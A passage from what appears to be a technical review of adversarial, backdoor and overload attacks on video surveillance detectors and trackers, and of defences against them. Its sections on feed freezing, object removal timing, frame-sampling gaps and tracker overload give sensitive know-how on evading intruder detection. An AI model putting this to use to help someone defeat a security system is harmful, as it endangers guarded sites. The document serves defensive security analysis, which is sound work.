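| MOTRv2 | 60.0 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 46.8 | 1.8 → 5.7; 3.8 |
| MeMOTR | 67.4 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 0.8 → 4.3; 4.6 |
| Samba | 62.9 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 48.0 | 1.0 → 2.2; 3.6 |
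| CO-MOT | 58.2 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 41.7 | 1.8 → 9.5; 10.9 |

The paper says that attacks designed for tracking-by-detection do not work well on these trackers. The table only partly supports this, since the older attack did about as much damage as the new ones to three of the five trackers. The new attacks have a clearer advantage on MOT20, which contains very crowded scenes. Corrupting the memory reduced MeMOTR's HOTA there from 69.6 to 37.7, while the older attack reduced it only to 62.5.

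MOTR is the best example of a tracker losing identities while still detecting objects. Under both new attacks on MOT17, its identity score fell from 70.4 to 42.2, but its detection score rose slightly, from 49.9 to about 51.4, so measuring detection alone would have missed the harm.

Bouzidi and colleagues also show an example in which altering one frame made MeMOTR drop every track. Although all the following frames were clean, it took 15 frames to start new tracks. That delay comes from a single example and is not a measured average. At 30 frames a second it lasts half a second, which is too short for an intruder to cross a yard, but everyone in view gets a new number and every rule based on elapsed time starts again.

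### Altering the picture before analysis

To make these edits, an attacker needs access to the video between the camera and the model, and time to compute them. Bouzidi's team needed about three seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 90 frames in that time, so the method works on recordings but not on a live feed.

Removing the intruder from the picture altogether may be more practical. A method for removing objects from video, published in August 2026, takes 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, which is two to five times too slow for a limit of 33 milliseconds per frame. But many systems skip frames. One that analyses every fifth frame at 30 frames a second needs a new picture only every 0.167 seconds, and the method would almost always keep up with that.

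Freezing the picture takes very little computation. Researchers tried it against video anomaly detectors in 2022. A frozen view of an empty yard contains no abnormal movement, so these detectors don't flag it. Sensor noise makes real frames differ slightly even when nothing moves, so a check for identical frames can reveal a crude freeze, but not a replay of older footage.

An attacker may also be able to corrupt the picture inside the camera. Some cameras use a trained network to turn the sensor's raw signal into a picture, and research presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 attacked this stage. An error there affects everything that follows, including what the operator sees. Bouzidi and colleagues simulated a different attack, which uses sound waves or electromagnetic interference to disturb the sensor and produce blur or coloured stripes. On MOT17 this lowered HOTA by 6 to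 16 points. They limited the disturbance to strengths that earlier researchers had produced on real cameras, but did not film the attack themselves. Any blur or stripes would harm tracking somewhat, so the careful choice of pattern may account for only part of the loss.

### Whether single-frame tests misstate the risk

In their 2026 survey, Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that tests on single colour pictures are a poor guide to surveillance risk. They judge an attack by whether its effect lasts, which sensors it fools, whether a person could plausibly carry it, and what it makes the whole system do. They also propose a ladder of five stages for testing:

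1. edited pictures and a single model
2. printed or wearable patterns at short range
3. changes of distance and camera
4. tracking over many frames
5. visible and thermal cameras together, and patterns that the wearer can activate at will

The survey has no experiments of its own, but the studies above support its argument about time. Single-frame results can overstate or understate an attack's danger. They exaggerate the danger of Huang's clothing for a site that uses QDTrack, where tracks broke up more often but the longest gap did not grow. They would completely miss the attack on MOTR and the identity swaps that Wang's walkers caused with every detection box still in place.

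These studies can't settle the argument about sensors, because none of them used a thermal camera. Even the night scenes in Huang's simulation are ordinary colour pictures. There is good reason to expect thermal cameras to respond differently, since printed colours need not change how much heat a surface gives off. However, the survey lists patches and clothing from 2023 to 2026 designed to fool colour and thermal cameras at once. A thermal camera therefore makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

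Yan's trials reached the second stage of the ladder. Huang's reached the third on film and the fourth in simulation, and Wang's trials with walkers reached the fourth on film. The ladder should also require researchers to measure ordinary errors, which the survey's reporting list omits. Without this measurement, the 14% of harmless crossings in which Deep OC-SORT confused two people would look like successful attacks.

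### Comparison with backdoors

A backdoor attacker has to influence how the model is made and later show the trigger to the camera. Someone using adversarial clothing only has to compute the pattern on a detector similar to the one at the site, then appear on camera wearing it. The walkers in Wang's experiment needed even less, but they did need another person nearby, so their method would not work in an empty yard at night. Altering the video feed requires access to the camera or the network.

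The filmed results suggest that a successful backdoor is more reliable than clothing designed to fool an unaltered model. In the cloaking experiment by Ma and colleagues, YOLOv3 missed people with a visible trigger in about 98% of frames, while Huang's clothing succeeded in about 75% of pictures. If detections were independent, the chance of detecting the wearer three times in a row would be 0.25³, or about 1 in 64, for the clothing, and 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000, for the backdoor. Different filming conditions probably explain part of the gap, because Ma's wearers were within ten metres of a phone, while Huang's were up to 30 metres from a raised surveillance camera. Poisoning also fails sometimes, and Ma's attack on Faster R-CNN succeeded in only 14% of frames when the attacker did not control training.

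Adversarial patterns can work on models the attacker has never seen, but the results for YOLOv12 show that an attacker can't count on this. A backdoor works only in the model that contains it and in copies or adaptations of that model, but one popular download can reach many sites, and the attacker knows in advance which trigger will work at all of them.

A guard watching the video sees the intruder during both a backdoor attack and an attack with clothing. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object, whereas strong adversarial patterns tend to be conspicuous. In Huang's filmed tests, detection rates were still 73 to 89% with a more natural-looking pattern. NapGuard, software that looks for such patterns, flagged an older one in 378 of 525 pictures but Huang's in only one, so this check is unreliable. An exchange of identities looks like two people walking past each other. If the attacker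 has altered the feed, the guard sees only the altered picture, and only a patrol or a second camera would reveal the intruder.

Replacing the model removes a backdoor and may also defeat a particular adversarial pattern, but the attacker can compute a new pattern. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend overlapping cameras and combining evidence over longer periods. Wang and colleagues suggest countering identity swaps by adding depth information, comparing appearance more carefully, and using motion models that don't assume constant speed. They warn that tuning a tracker to expect unusual movement may cause more errors in ordinary use.

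When a detector draws no box around a person in a recording, the cause could be either a backdoor or adversarial clothing, and the owner has to find out which before choosing a remedy. One useful test is to run the recording through a model of the same design that someone else trained on different data. A backdoor's trigger should have no effect on that model, while an adversarial pattern often will. Adversarial patterns don't always work on other models, however, so if the second model detects the person, a backdoor is more likely but not proven.

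## Calculations and timing measurements: what real-time processing changes

Most of the experiments so far used recordings, where a model can take as long as it needs with each frame. A live system has a frame budget, the time available to process one frame, which is about 33 milliseconds at 30 frames a second and about 17 milliseconds at 60. Some of the shortcuts designers use to stay within this budget give the system fewer chances to notice an intruder. An attacker can also try to use up the budget.

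### What has to fit into the budget

Decoding, the detector, the tracker and the alarm rule all take time. Suppose decoding takes 2 milliseconds, the detector 20 and the tracker 4. If the system finishes one frame before it starts the next, each frame takes 26 milliseconds, which leaves 7 milliseconds to spare.

Many systems instead overlap the stages, with the tracker working on one frame while the detector starts on the next. The slowest stage then limits the frame rate. The tracker could take five times as long, 20 milliseconds, before the frame rate fell, although each result would arrive 16 milliseconds later. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, timed the stages running one after the other, and caution that their slowdowns could be larger or smaller when the stages overlap.

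A system that can't keep up with incoming video has to queue frames or drop some. At 30 frames per second, ten seconds of video contain 300 frames. If each frame takes 100 milliseconds to process, a system that keeps them all needs 30 seconds, and its last result is 20 seconds late. A system that drops frames stays up to date but examines only 100 of the 300.

### Shortcuts and their effect on a backdoor

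Small models do less arithmetic per frame but can still hold a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' attack on video segmentation, for example, worked on EdgeTAM, which can run on a phone. The results above don't compare the same backdoor in small and large versions of one detector, so they don't show whether shrinking the model weakens the backdoor. Small models also make more ordinary errors, so misses caused by a backdoor would be harder to recognise.

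Lower resolution can weaken a backdoor by shrinking the trigger, as the trigger-size tests in *DETOUR* suggest. But it also makes people harder to detect, and an attacker who knows the model's input size can prepare for it.

Reduced precision means storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits, such as 16 or 8 instead of 32. The available evidence on how this affects attacks is mixed, and it comes from overload attacks on unaltered models. Gu and colleagues computed their attack on the original model and found that it still produced false boxes on the 16-bit version. But they also cite EVADE, a 2025 evaluation by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, which found that several published overload attacks lost most of their effect on other hardware, in other model formats or at other precisions.

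A backdoor may tolerate rounding better than those attacks, because it doesn't depend on finely tuned pixel changes, but this is a guess. In principle, an attacker could train a model whose backdoor appears only after rounding. A buyer should therefore test the converted model that will run on the device, not just the original.

Load shedding means dropping frames when the system is busy. Saurez, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Utility-Aware Load Shedding for Real-time Video Analytics at the Edge*, calculate the share of frames to drop from the rate at which they arrive and the rate at which the system can process them:

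share to drop = 1 − (frames processed per second / frames arriving per second)

At 100 milliseconds a frame, the system can process 10 frames a second. If 30 arrive each second, it has to drop two thirds of them. Dropping frames at random would lose about two thirds of those that show the target. The researchers instead score each frame by how closely its colours match the target's and drop the lowest-scoring frames.

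The tests used simulated street-camera videos, with red cars among the targets. Nearly all the frames with a target got through until the system was dropping almost every frame. The method needs to know the target's colour in advance, so it is better suited to searching for a red car than to watching for unknown intruders. The tests did not involve a backdoor. A backdoor in the detector could not influence which frames this method drops, because the method chooses them before the detector runs, but every dropped frame removes a chance to detect a person.

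Some systems also save time by rechecking fewer classifications. In SurveilEdge, the design by Wang and colleagues described earlier, a small model classifies moving regions and sends the uncertain ones to a larger model. The range of confidence scores that counts as uncertain, from β to α, depends on the load. The system lowers α, to no less than 0.5, when regions wait too long and raises it, to no more than 1, when there is time to spare. It then sets β = γ(1 − α), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

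If γ is 0.8, α can reach 1 in a quiet period, which makes β zero, so the larger model checks everything. In a busy period α can fall to 0.5, which makes β 0.4, so the larger model checks only regions with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. If a backdoor in the small model gives an intruder a score of 0.1, the larger model still checks that region in the quiet period, but the system discards it in the busy period. This is a calculation from the formulas, not an experimental result, but it suggests that heavy load can make a backdoor more effective.

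### Ten seconds in view

The effect of skipped frames is easier to calculate. If a person is in view for 10 seconds at 30 frames a second, and a backdoor hides them in 90% of frames, the alarm rule still receives detections of them from about 30 of the 300 frames. We assume for now that frames are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next.

An alarm that needs only one detection almost never fails, because the chance of missing the person in all 300 frames is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. If the system samples one frame a second, it checks only ten frames, and the chance that the alarm fails rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

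Now suppose the system examines every frame but needs three detections in a row. The chance that three given frames all contain a detection is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. A run can start at the first frame, or at any of the next 297 if the frame before it was a miss. The expected number of runs is therefore

0.001 × (1 + 297 × 0.9) ≈ 0.27

The chance of getting none is about e^−0.27, so the alarm fails about 76% of the time. If the rule needs three detections in a row and the system samples only one frame a second, the alarm fails more than 99% of the time. The ASR over frames is 90% in all these cases, and the alarm rule alone raises the chance of failure from almost zero to almost one.

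A rule that tolerates gaps does much better. An alarm that needs three detections in any ten frames fails less than 12% of the time at the full frame rate. But it also raises more false alarms. If false boxes appear independently in 1% of frames, a given ten-frame window is about 14 times as likely to contain three of them as to contain three in a row. A site would have to decide whether its operators can handle the extra alarms.

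Some trackers also tolerate gaps. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that ByteTrack, for example, separates high-confidence boxes from low-confidence ones. A low-confidence box can continue a track but not start one. A backdoor that lowers the confidence of the intruder's boxes without removing them might therefore fail to break an existing track but still prevent a new one.

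### When misses come in blocks

Real frames aren't independent. A person's distance and angle to the camera hardly change in a thirtieth of a second, so if the detector misses them in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. A simple model divides the ten seconds into blocks of equal length and assumes that the detector finds the person in either all of a block's frames or none of them. It misses each block with 90% probability, independently of the others. The ASR over frames, averaged across many crossings, is still 90%.

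| Length of block | Alarm fails: one detection needed | Alarm fails: one frame a second, one detection needed | Alarm fails: three detections in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | Almost 0% | 35% | 76% |
| 10 frames | 4% | 35% | 4% |
| 1 second | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 5 seconds | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10 seconds | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Long blocks favour the attacker because they give the system few independent chances to detect the person. With one-second blocks, the 300 frames give only ten independent chances, so examining every frame is no better than sampling one per second. With a single ten-second block, the detector misses the person in every frame nine times out of ten, and no alarm rule that relies on the detector can help in those cases.

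Short blocks can have the opposite effect. If the rule needs three detections in a row, blocks of ten frames reduce the chance of failure from 76% to 4%, because every detected block contains a long enough run. An attacker facing this rule would prefer isolated detections or none.

Some evidence suggests that long blocks of missed frames occur in practice. In the cloaking experiment by Ma and colleagues, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in about 98% of counted frames. If frames were independent, a video of 600 frames, roughly the average length, would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing no detections. Yet 11 of 16 videos contained none, so the misses must have depended heavily on conditions that lasted for a whole video. Researchers would therefore have to report alarm failures for each crossing and each rule.

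### Predictable sampling

A system that always samples at the same interval also has predictable blind spots. *Adversarially Robust Frame Sampling with Bounded Irregularities* (Li and Wang, 2020) describes a cloud service that analysed only the first frame of every second. When other researchers inserted an unrelated image at each of those points, the service's labels described only the inserted images.

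A random starting point is not enough protection, because the interval stays fixed and an attacker can find a favourable offset within a few attempts. Li and Wang instead take each sample at a uniformly random point within its own interval, so the gap between neighbouring samples varies slightly but stays close to the average. They prove that if a set of frames keeps recurring in a video, the chance of missing all of them falls exponentially with their total duration.

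Suppose the detector finds an intruder in the same three frames of every second. A system that samples every thirtieth frame catches all of these moments or none, depending on where it starts. If it picks a random frame in each second, it misses the intruder for ten seconds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, the same 35% as before. (Li and Wang's samples are not fully independent over such a short time, so their method would give a somewhat different figure.)

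The irregular timing slightly reduced accuracy when the researchers classified YouTube videos. It helps most against an attacker who edits the feed or can show a trigger at chosen moments. If the trigger is always in view, the attacker gains nothing from timing, and sampling more often would help more.

### How false boxes use up the budget

An overload attack aims to make the system too slow to respond in time. It targets a stage whose workload depends on what is in the picture. A typical detector's neural network does the same amount of arithmetic for an empty yard as for a crowd, but NMS compares the boxes that the network produces, so its work grows with the number of boxes.

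*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides NMS into four steps. Discarding low-confidence boxes takes time proportional to the number of boxes, and sorting the rest takes slightly more. Computing the overlap between pairs and removing duplicates each take time proportional to the square of the number of boxes. An image with 28 boxes has 378 pairs to compare, while one with 20,000 has about 200 million. Below a certain number of boxes, fixed overheads hide this growth, which is why NMS takes a negligible share of the time in ordinary use.

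The attack slightly changes each picture to raise the confidence of as many boxes as possible. Earlier attacks also tried to keep the boxes small and well separated so that NMS would not remove them. Chen and colleagues found that this adds little, since NMS must compare the boxes whether or not it keeps them.

The table shows the average time a small version of YOLOv5 took per photograph, including NMS, on four processors. The test used 1,000 photographs from COCO.

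| Processor | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for use near cameras | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti, a desktop graphics card | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| Nvidia A10, a data-centre card | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| Nvidia A100, a larger data-centre card | 16 ms | 54 ms |

All four stayed within a limit of 33 milliseconds on the original pictures and exceeded it on the altered ones. Altering only a quarter of the pictures raised the Jetson's average time to 81 milliseconds.

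Faster hardware did not solve the problem. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) profiled the software to find out why. On small devices, the comparisons take most of the time. Larger graphics cards compute them quickly, but the system then spends its time moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor.

These results seem to conflict with EVADE, which, according to Gu and colleagues, found that the delays often stayed within what the rest of the system could tolerate. Chen's tests don't resolve the conflict, because the researchers had complete access to the victim model and altered each picture specifically for it. An attacker who has to guess the model, its software and its settings may do much worse. A site can't assume either result and has to time its own system.

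Preparing the pictures also took far too long for live use. Chen and colleagues needed about three minutes for 16 pictures, or 11 seconds each. To attack a live feed this way, someone would need a pattern computed in advance and access to the video between the camera and the model, and with that access they could simply freeze the picture instead.

A backdoor avoids both problems because the trigger can be in the scene and the attacker does the computing during training. With the Sponge backdoor by Zhang and colleagues, processing took 137.5 milliseconds per image on a graphics card, so an overload backdoor can exceed the frame budget on real hardware. A measurement on the kind of small computer that many sites install near their cameras would be more informative, because Chen's figures differ so much between devices.

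### Moving the overload to the tracker

Detectors without NMS avoid this bottleneck, but the tracker still has to match their boxes to its tracks. With *T* tracks and *D* boxes, it compares up to *T* × *D* pairs every frame, and the running time of the assignment step can grow even faster. False boxes also start false tracks, which remain in memory for later frames.

The SlowTrack attack (2024) exploits this memory. Tracks can build up even when the detector limits the number of boxes per frame. Suppose the detector passes on at most 500 boxes per frame, and the tracker keeps a lost track for 30 frames. If every box starts a new track, the tracker can accumulate 500 × 30 = 15,000 tracks. Comparing each of them with 500 boxes takes 7.5 million comparisons per frame, while 20 tracks and 20 boxes need 400.

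Gu and colleagues used TrackFlood, an attack they published in September 2026, to test whether removing NMS protects a system. They computed one fixed pattern for each of three detectors without NMS and added it unchanged to every frame of real driving footage. An attacker doesn't need to compute the pattern during the attack, but needs access to the video and the detector's weights. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255 at the standard limit, and by at most 32 in a stress test.

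The researchers timed everything on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful device from the same family as Chen's. Each cell in the table gives the slowdown of the detector and tracker together, followed by the share of frames that took longer than 33 milliseconds. OC-SORT is another common tracker.

| Detector | ByteTrack, standard limit | ByteTrack, stress test | OC-SORT, standard limit | OC-SORT, stress test |
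|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | 1.47×; 0% | 6.90×; 62% | 2.11×; 0% | 13.54×; 100% |
| YOLO26-n | 1.18×; 0% | 3.10×; 0% | 1.37×; 0% | 5.09×; 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | 1.09×; 0% | 1.90×; 26% | 1.11×; 0% | 2.19×; 78% |

The detector's running time stayed within 1% of normal in all these tests, so the tracker caused the slowdown. This supports the paper's main claim that using a detector without NMS does not make the whole system immune. At the standard perturbation limit, however, the attack only used up spare time, and severe slowdowns appeared only with a perturbation four times as large.

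With RT-DETR and ByteTrack at the standard limit, the slowdown ranged from 1.05 to 1.22 times, depending on the pattern and the frames. Many false boxes had labels that don't matter for driving, such as chairs and umbrellas. A system that discards such boxes before tracking would avoid part of the load, although the attacker might be able to target relevant labels instead.

### What the defences cost

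One way to protect NMS is to retrain the detector to produce fewer false boxes under attack. Underload, a defence by Wang and colleagues, trains the detector on attacked pictures. Most of the changes to these pictures are in the background, because false boxes appear there more easily than on real objects. Training continues until the number of boxes fits the hardware's capacity.

On a Jetson Orin NX, the defence raised the processing rate under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second, but it reduced accuracy on clean images. For YOLOv5, mAP@0.5 fell from 73.3 to 68.9 on VOC, from 51.3 to 43.6 on COCO and from 50.7 to 34.6 on a set of driving images. The driving images mostly show small objects against a large background, much like the view from a camera overlooking a yard. A surveillance site might therefore lose more accuracy than the VOC result suggests, even when no one is attacking it.

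A defence that needs less computation is to cap the number of boxes that enter the tracker. Gu and colleagues tested this against TrackFlood. With RT-DETR and a cap of ten boxes, the slowdown fell from 1.08× to 1.01×, but only 42% of the boxes in clean video got through, which is a poor trade against such a mild attack. With YOLO26 and a cap of five, the slowdown fell from 1.17× to 1.03×, and 67% of the boxes in clean video got through.

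A cap also creates a new way to hide someone. The tracker receives only the boxes with the highest confidence, so if an attacker produces enough false boxes that score higher than the intruder's, the cap removes the intruder's box. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the cap limits the work but does not guarantee a correct result. They did not test it against an attacker who adapts to it.

TrackShield, which Gu and most of the same colleagues published in October 2026, works inside the tracker. It learns how many tracks and matches are normal for the scene. When those numbers grow unusually, it first limits new tracks and then deletes young or poorly matched ones. A separate limit, which is always active, restricts how many tracks and boxes enter each round of matching.

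The researchers tested it against a version of SlowTrack that could change the picture by any amount. The table gives their main results on one street video from MOT17. They measured accuracy in a separate run with different detector settings.

| Measurement | Clean, no defence | Clean, TrackShield | Attack, no defence | Attack, TrackShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking time | 3.27 ms | 4.35 ms | 139.90 ms | 6.27 ms |
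| Time within which 99% of frames finish | 41.4 ms | 42.4 ms | 190.9 ms | 48.8 ms |
| Average number of tracks in memory | 20.5 | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 1.8 |
| Tracking accuracy (MOTA) | 57.57 | 56.51 | −1,544.08 | −0.07 |
| Missed boxes, out of 12,075 | 3,860 | 4,007 | 8,263 | 12,047 |
| False boxes | 1,175 | 1,162 | 189,508 | 36 |

The defence restored the speed but lowered accuracy on clean video by 1.06 points. The whole system was too slow for a 33-millisecond budget both before the attack and with the defence, so the researchers used a 50-millisecond deadline. Under attack, every frame missed this deadline without the defence, compared with 0.7% with it.

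The accuracy under attack is much less encouraging. MOTA, the measure in the table, subtracts all the errors from a perfect score:

MOTA = 100 × (1 − (missed boxes + false boxes + identity switches) / true boxes)

A tracker that reports nothing misses every box and scores zero, so TrackShield's score of −0.07 is practically the same as reporting nothing. TrackShield missed more people than the undefended tracker did because its second step deletes every new track while the unusual growth continues.

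Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they put a timely answer ahead of an accurate one. This makes sense for a car, which can slow down or hand over control if it detects that its tracker is unreliable. At a guarded site, however, the defence could hide a fault that would otherwise be obvious. The operator would see a nearly empty yard, displayed on time, instead of thousands of false boxes and a growing delay.

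The site would therefore need to treat the defence's activity as an alarm. In the accuracy test, TrackShield detected unusual growth in 94.8% of attacked frames and 5.2% of clean ones. A rule that waits for the warning to persist could probably distinguish attacks from false warnings, although the researchers did not test one.

The defence also has to run before the time-consuming work. The attack raised average tracking time to 26.65 seconds per frame on a version of the BoT-SORT tracker that compares people's appearance. TrackShield reduced this only to 10.94 seconds, because the tracker runs its appearance network on every box before the defence discards any. A cap between the detector and the tracker would limit that work too, and Gu and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

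### From moving cars to fixed cameras

Most of this research focuses on driving. TrackFlood used driving footage, and TrackShield assumes a driving system even though its test videos show pedestrians. A short delay can be disastrous in a car. Wang and colleagues report that SlowTrack raised the vehicle crash rate to 95%. In surveillance, however, a guard loses very little if an alarm comes a fifth of a second late.

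Fixed cameras differ in other ways that could help the defender. For example, they don't need BoT-SORT's correction for camera movement, which took about 12 to 21 milliseconds per frame in TrackFlood's tests. With YOLOv10 at the standard limit, 12% of frames missed the deadline with the correction on, and none did with it off.

Systems such as SurveilEdge also compare frames and analyse only the regions that have changed. A pattern that is the same in every frame largely cancels out in this comparison, so it would reach the model only where something else moves. But a fixed view also gives the attacker a nearly constant background, and a pattern made for that one view might produce more false boxes than one made for many streets.

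It isn't clear whether sparse scenes are safer from these attacks than crowded ones. TrackFlood slowed the tracker most on a crowded clip, by a factor of 1.94 to 3.54 depending on the detector, and least on a sparse one, by a factor of 1.06 to 1.69. But TrackShield tested SlowTrack on seven videos, and the attack failed on the one that had the most tracks without the attack. Processing took only 6% longer on that video, compared with about 4.5 to 5 times as long on the other six.

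A slowdown helps an intruder most when combined with another attack. If every frame takes 137.5 milliseconds, as with the Sponge backdoor, and the system drops the frames it can't process, it still examines about 73 frames in ten seconds, which is plenty to detect someone who isn't hidden. But if a backdoor also hides the person in 90% of frames, and the frames are independent, a rule that requires three detections in a row fails about 94% of the time, compared with 76% without the slowdown.

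If the system keeps every frame instead, those ten seconds take about 41 seconds to process. The alarm may still sound, but up to 31 seconds late, and by then the person could be out of view. Several cameras often share one processor, and Chen and colleagues warn that an overload can then exhaust the resources that other tasks need. Too many boxes at one camera could therefore delay the alarms from all the others, so a fair test at a surveillance site would have to time every feed on the shared processor.

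## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

Limiting the number of boxes and tracks can keep a system fast, but it doesn't remove a backdoor. To find or remove one, a defender can check the training data, scan the trained model, repair it, or monitor its behavior in use. Which of these methods a defender can use depends on their access to the system. A developer who trains a detector has its data and weights, while someone who buys a finished camera may see only the boxes and alarms it produces.

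### Checking the training data

A developer who finds the poisoned pictures can delete them before training. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods for finding them need the complete training set and assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by poisoning it. These methods don't help against an attacker who controls training or alters the finished weights.

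Activation clustering is one such method for image classifiers. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training picture through it, and records the values in one of the last layers. An algorithm then splits the pictures that share a label into two groups by the similarity of their values. If one group is unusually small or distinct, someone inspects its pictures. The method works because the model uses shape and fur to label a real dog "dog" but uses the trigger to label a poisoned picture "dog", so the two pictures produce different values inside the network.

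This method may have nothing to sort after a disappearance attack on a detector, because a person whose annotation the attacker has deleted has no label. A developer could instead run a trusted detector over the training images and review every person it finds who has no annotation. This check would also flag accidental annotation mistakes, and it would miss poisoning that leaves every annotation correct, as one version of BadTrack does.

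TrojAI, a multi-year programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concentrated on finished models and left out data checks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that it did so because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or nothing of how they were trained.

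### Searching a finished model for a trigger

The TrojAI teams developed two main ways to scan a model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running it on any input. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would act as a trigger, which takes more computation. If it finds a suspiciously effective one, the model may have a backdoor.

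For a detector that might hide people, the search goes roughly like this:

1. The defender chooses an error to look for, such as a person losing their box.
2. Software places a candidate patch on the people in a set of clean pictures and runs the detector.
3. It works backwards through the network to calculate which changes to the patch would lower the detector's confidence that it sees a person, and makes those changes.
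4. It repeats the last two steps many times. If a small patch ends up hiding nearly everyone, the defender flags the model.

Backdoors in object detectors are hard to find because the defender has to search so many possibilities. A detector with 80 classes can mistake one class for another in 80 × 79 = 6,320 ways, and the defender doesn't know the trigger's size, shape or style either. ODSCAN, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues published in 2024, narrows the search by assuming that the trigger acts locally and makes the detector mistake one particular class of object for another, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. It also treats the trigger as a single-colour patch and adjusts the colour during the search.

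Several of ODSCAN's developers also worked on TrojAI. In the TrojAI final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger. Their assessment combines models for images, text and other tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about scanning object detectors for backdoors. They also warn that a technique that works in one domain often fails in another.

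Popovic and colleagues also found what they call natural trojans. Models often learn misleading shortcuts by themselves, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger. A scan may therefore flag a model that nobody has tampered with. The researchers argue that an effective trigger is a vulnerability whether or not someone planted it. This seems right for a buyer deciding whether to install a detector, but a positive result is poor evidence that the supplier tampered with the model.

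### Where ODSCAN failed

In a much harder test of ODSCAN, published in August 2026, researchers trained 72 clean detectors and 216 backdoored ones, using YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on COCO and VOC. All the backdoors affected the whole scene: Sponge fills it with false boxes, Blinding removes all detections, and global misclassification relabels every object. ODSCAN classified every model as clean, so it missed all 216 backdoors. Raising the number of search rounds from 30 to 100 did not help.

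These results conflict less than they seem to with TrojAI's favourable evaluation of ODSCAN, because the backdoors do not fit ODSCAN's assumptions. ODSCAN searches for a patch of one colour that makes the detector mistake one class for another, such as people for dogs, so it has little chance of finding them. Blinding and global misclassification affect every class, so there is no particular victim class to find. Sponge produces arbitrary false boxes, so there is no particular target class. Some of the triggers also had patterns that a patch of one colour cannot imitate.

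The attack's aim may not be the whole explanation, however. The researchers added 360 models in 18 more test setups, which included attacks on single objects and two newer detectors. They scored each scanner by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and ODSCAN averaged 0.58. The researchers, who were testing a rival method, used the settings from the original ODSCAN paper. ODSCAN's developers might have got better results with settings chosen for these models, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger would also have trouble choosing those settings.

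### Counting predictions before NMS

The same study proposes DistScan, which uses an observed pattern in a detector's raw predictions instead of looking for a trigger. Before NMS, these predictions roughly reflect how common each class was in the training data. Planting a backdoor disturbs these proportions even in images without the trigger. Relabelling attacks, for example, make the attacker's chosen class more frequent.

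The defender runs the detector on clean pictures, discards predictions with extremely low confidence, and counts the rest by class. The next step is to compare the shares with those in the training data, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are a class's two shares and *m* is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* ln(*q*/*m*)

with each sum taken over all classes. It is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose the training data contain 60% people, 30% cars and 10% dogs. A clean detector whose raw predictions split 58, 31 and 11% has a divergence of about 0.0002. A backdoored one that leans towards dogs, with 45, 30 and 25%, has a divergence of about 0.022, roughly 90 times as much. DistScan flags any model above a set threshold.

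The method found 204 of the 216 scene-wide backdoors and raised one false alarm, for an average accuracy of 97%. This is a best case, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing, as they also did for the competing methods. In the 18 further settings, the average AUROC was 0.87, clearly better than ODSCAN's but far from perfect.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. For Faster R-CNN, the defender has to use cropped pictures of single objects, because accuracy on VOC falls from 96% to 68% with ordinary photographs. On COCO, raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 causes a similar drop in accuracy for the same detector.

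DistScan can't find a backdoor in a surveillance detector that recognises only people. Every prediction belongs to the same class, so that class's share is always 100% and the divergence is always zero. With two or three classes, DistScan can compare their shares, but the tests used datasets with 20 and 80 classes.

The researchers also kept only backdoors that worked almost every time. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) found that scanners work less well on image classifiers when a backdoor fires only rarely. A scan covers only the model the defender examines, so it would miss a backdoor that stays dormant until someone adapts the model or runs it on altered hardware.

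### Repair by adversarial fine-tuning

A site that finds a backdoor would do best to replace the detector with a clean one. Repair matters when no clean replacement exists, or when a developer only suspects a backdoor and wants to reduce the risk. The obvious method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on clean pictures. Because these pictures don't contain the trigger, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the model to change its response to it.

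Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, create a substitute for the missing trigger:

1. The defender takes a clean picture and picks an object that the detector finds reliably.
2. Software calculates a slight change to the pixels inside that object's box that makes the detector either miss the object or mislabel it. It leans towards whichever error is easier to cause, because a planted weakness should be easier to exploit.
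3. Further training teaches the detector to give the right answer on both the original picture and the changed one.
4. The defender repeats this with other pictures and objects.

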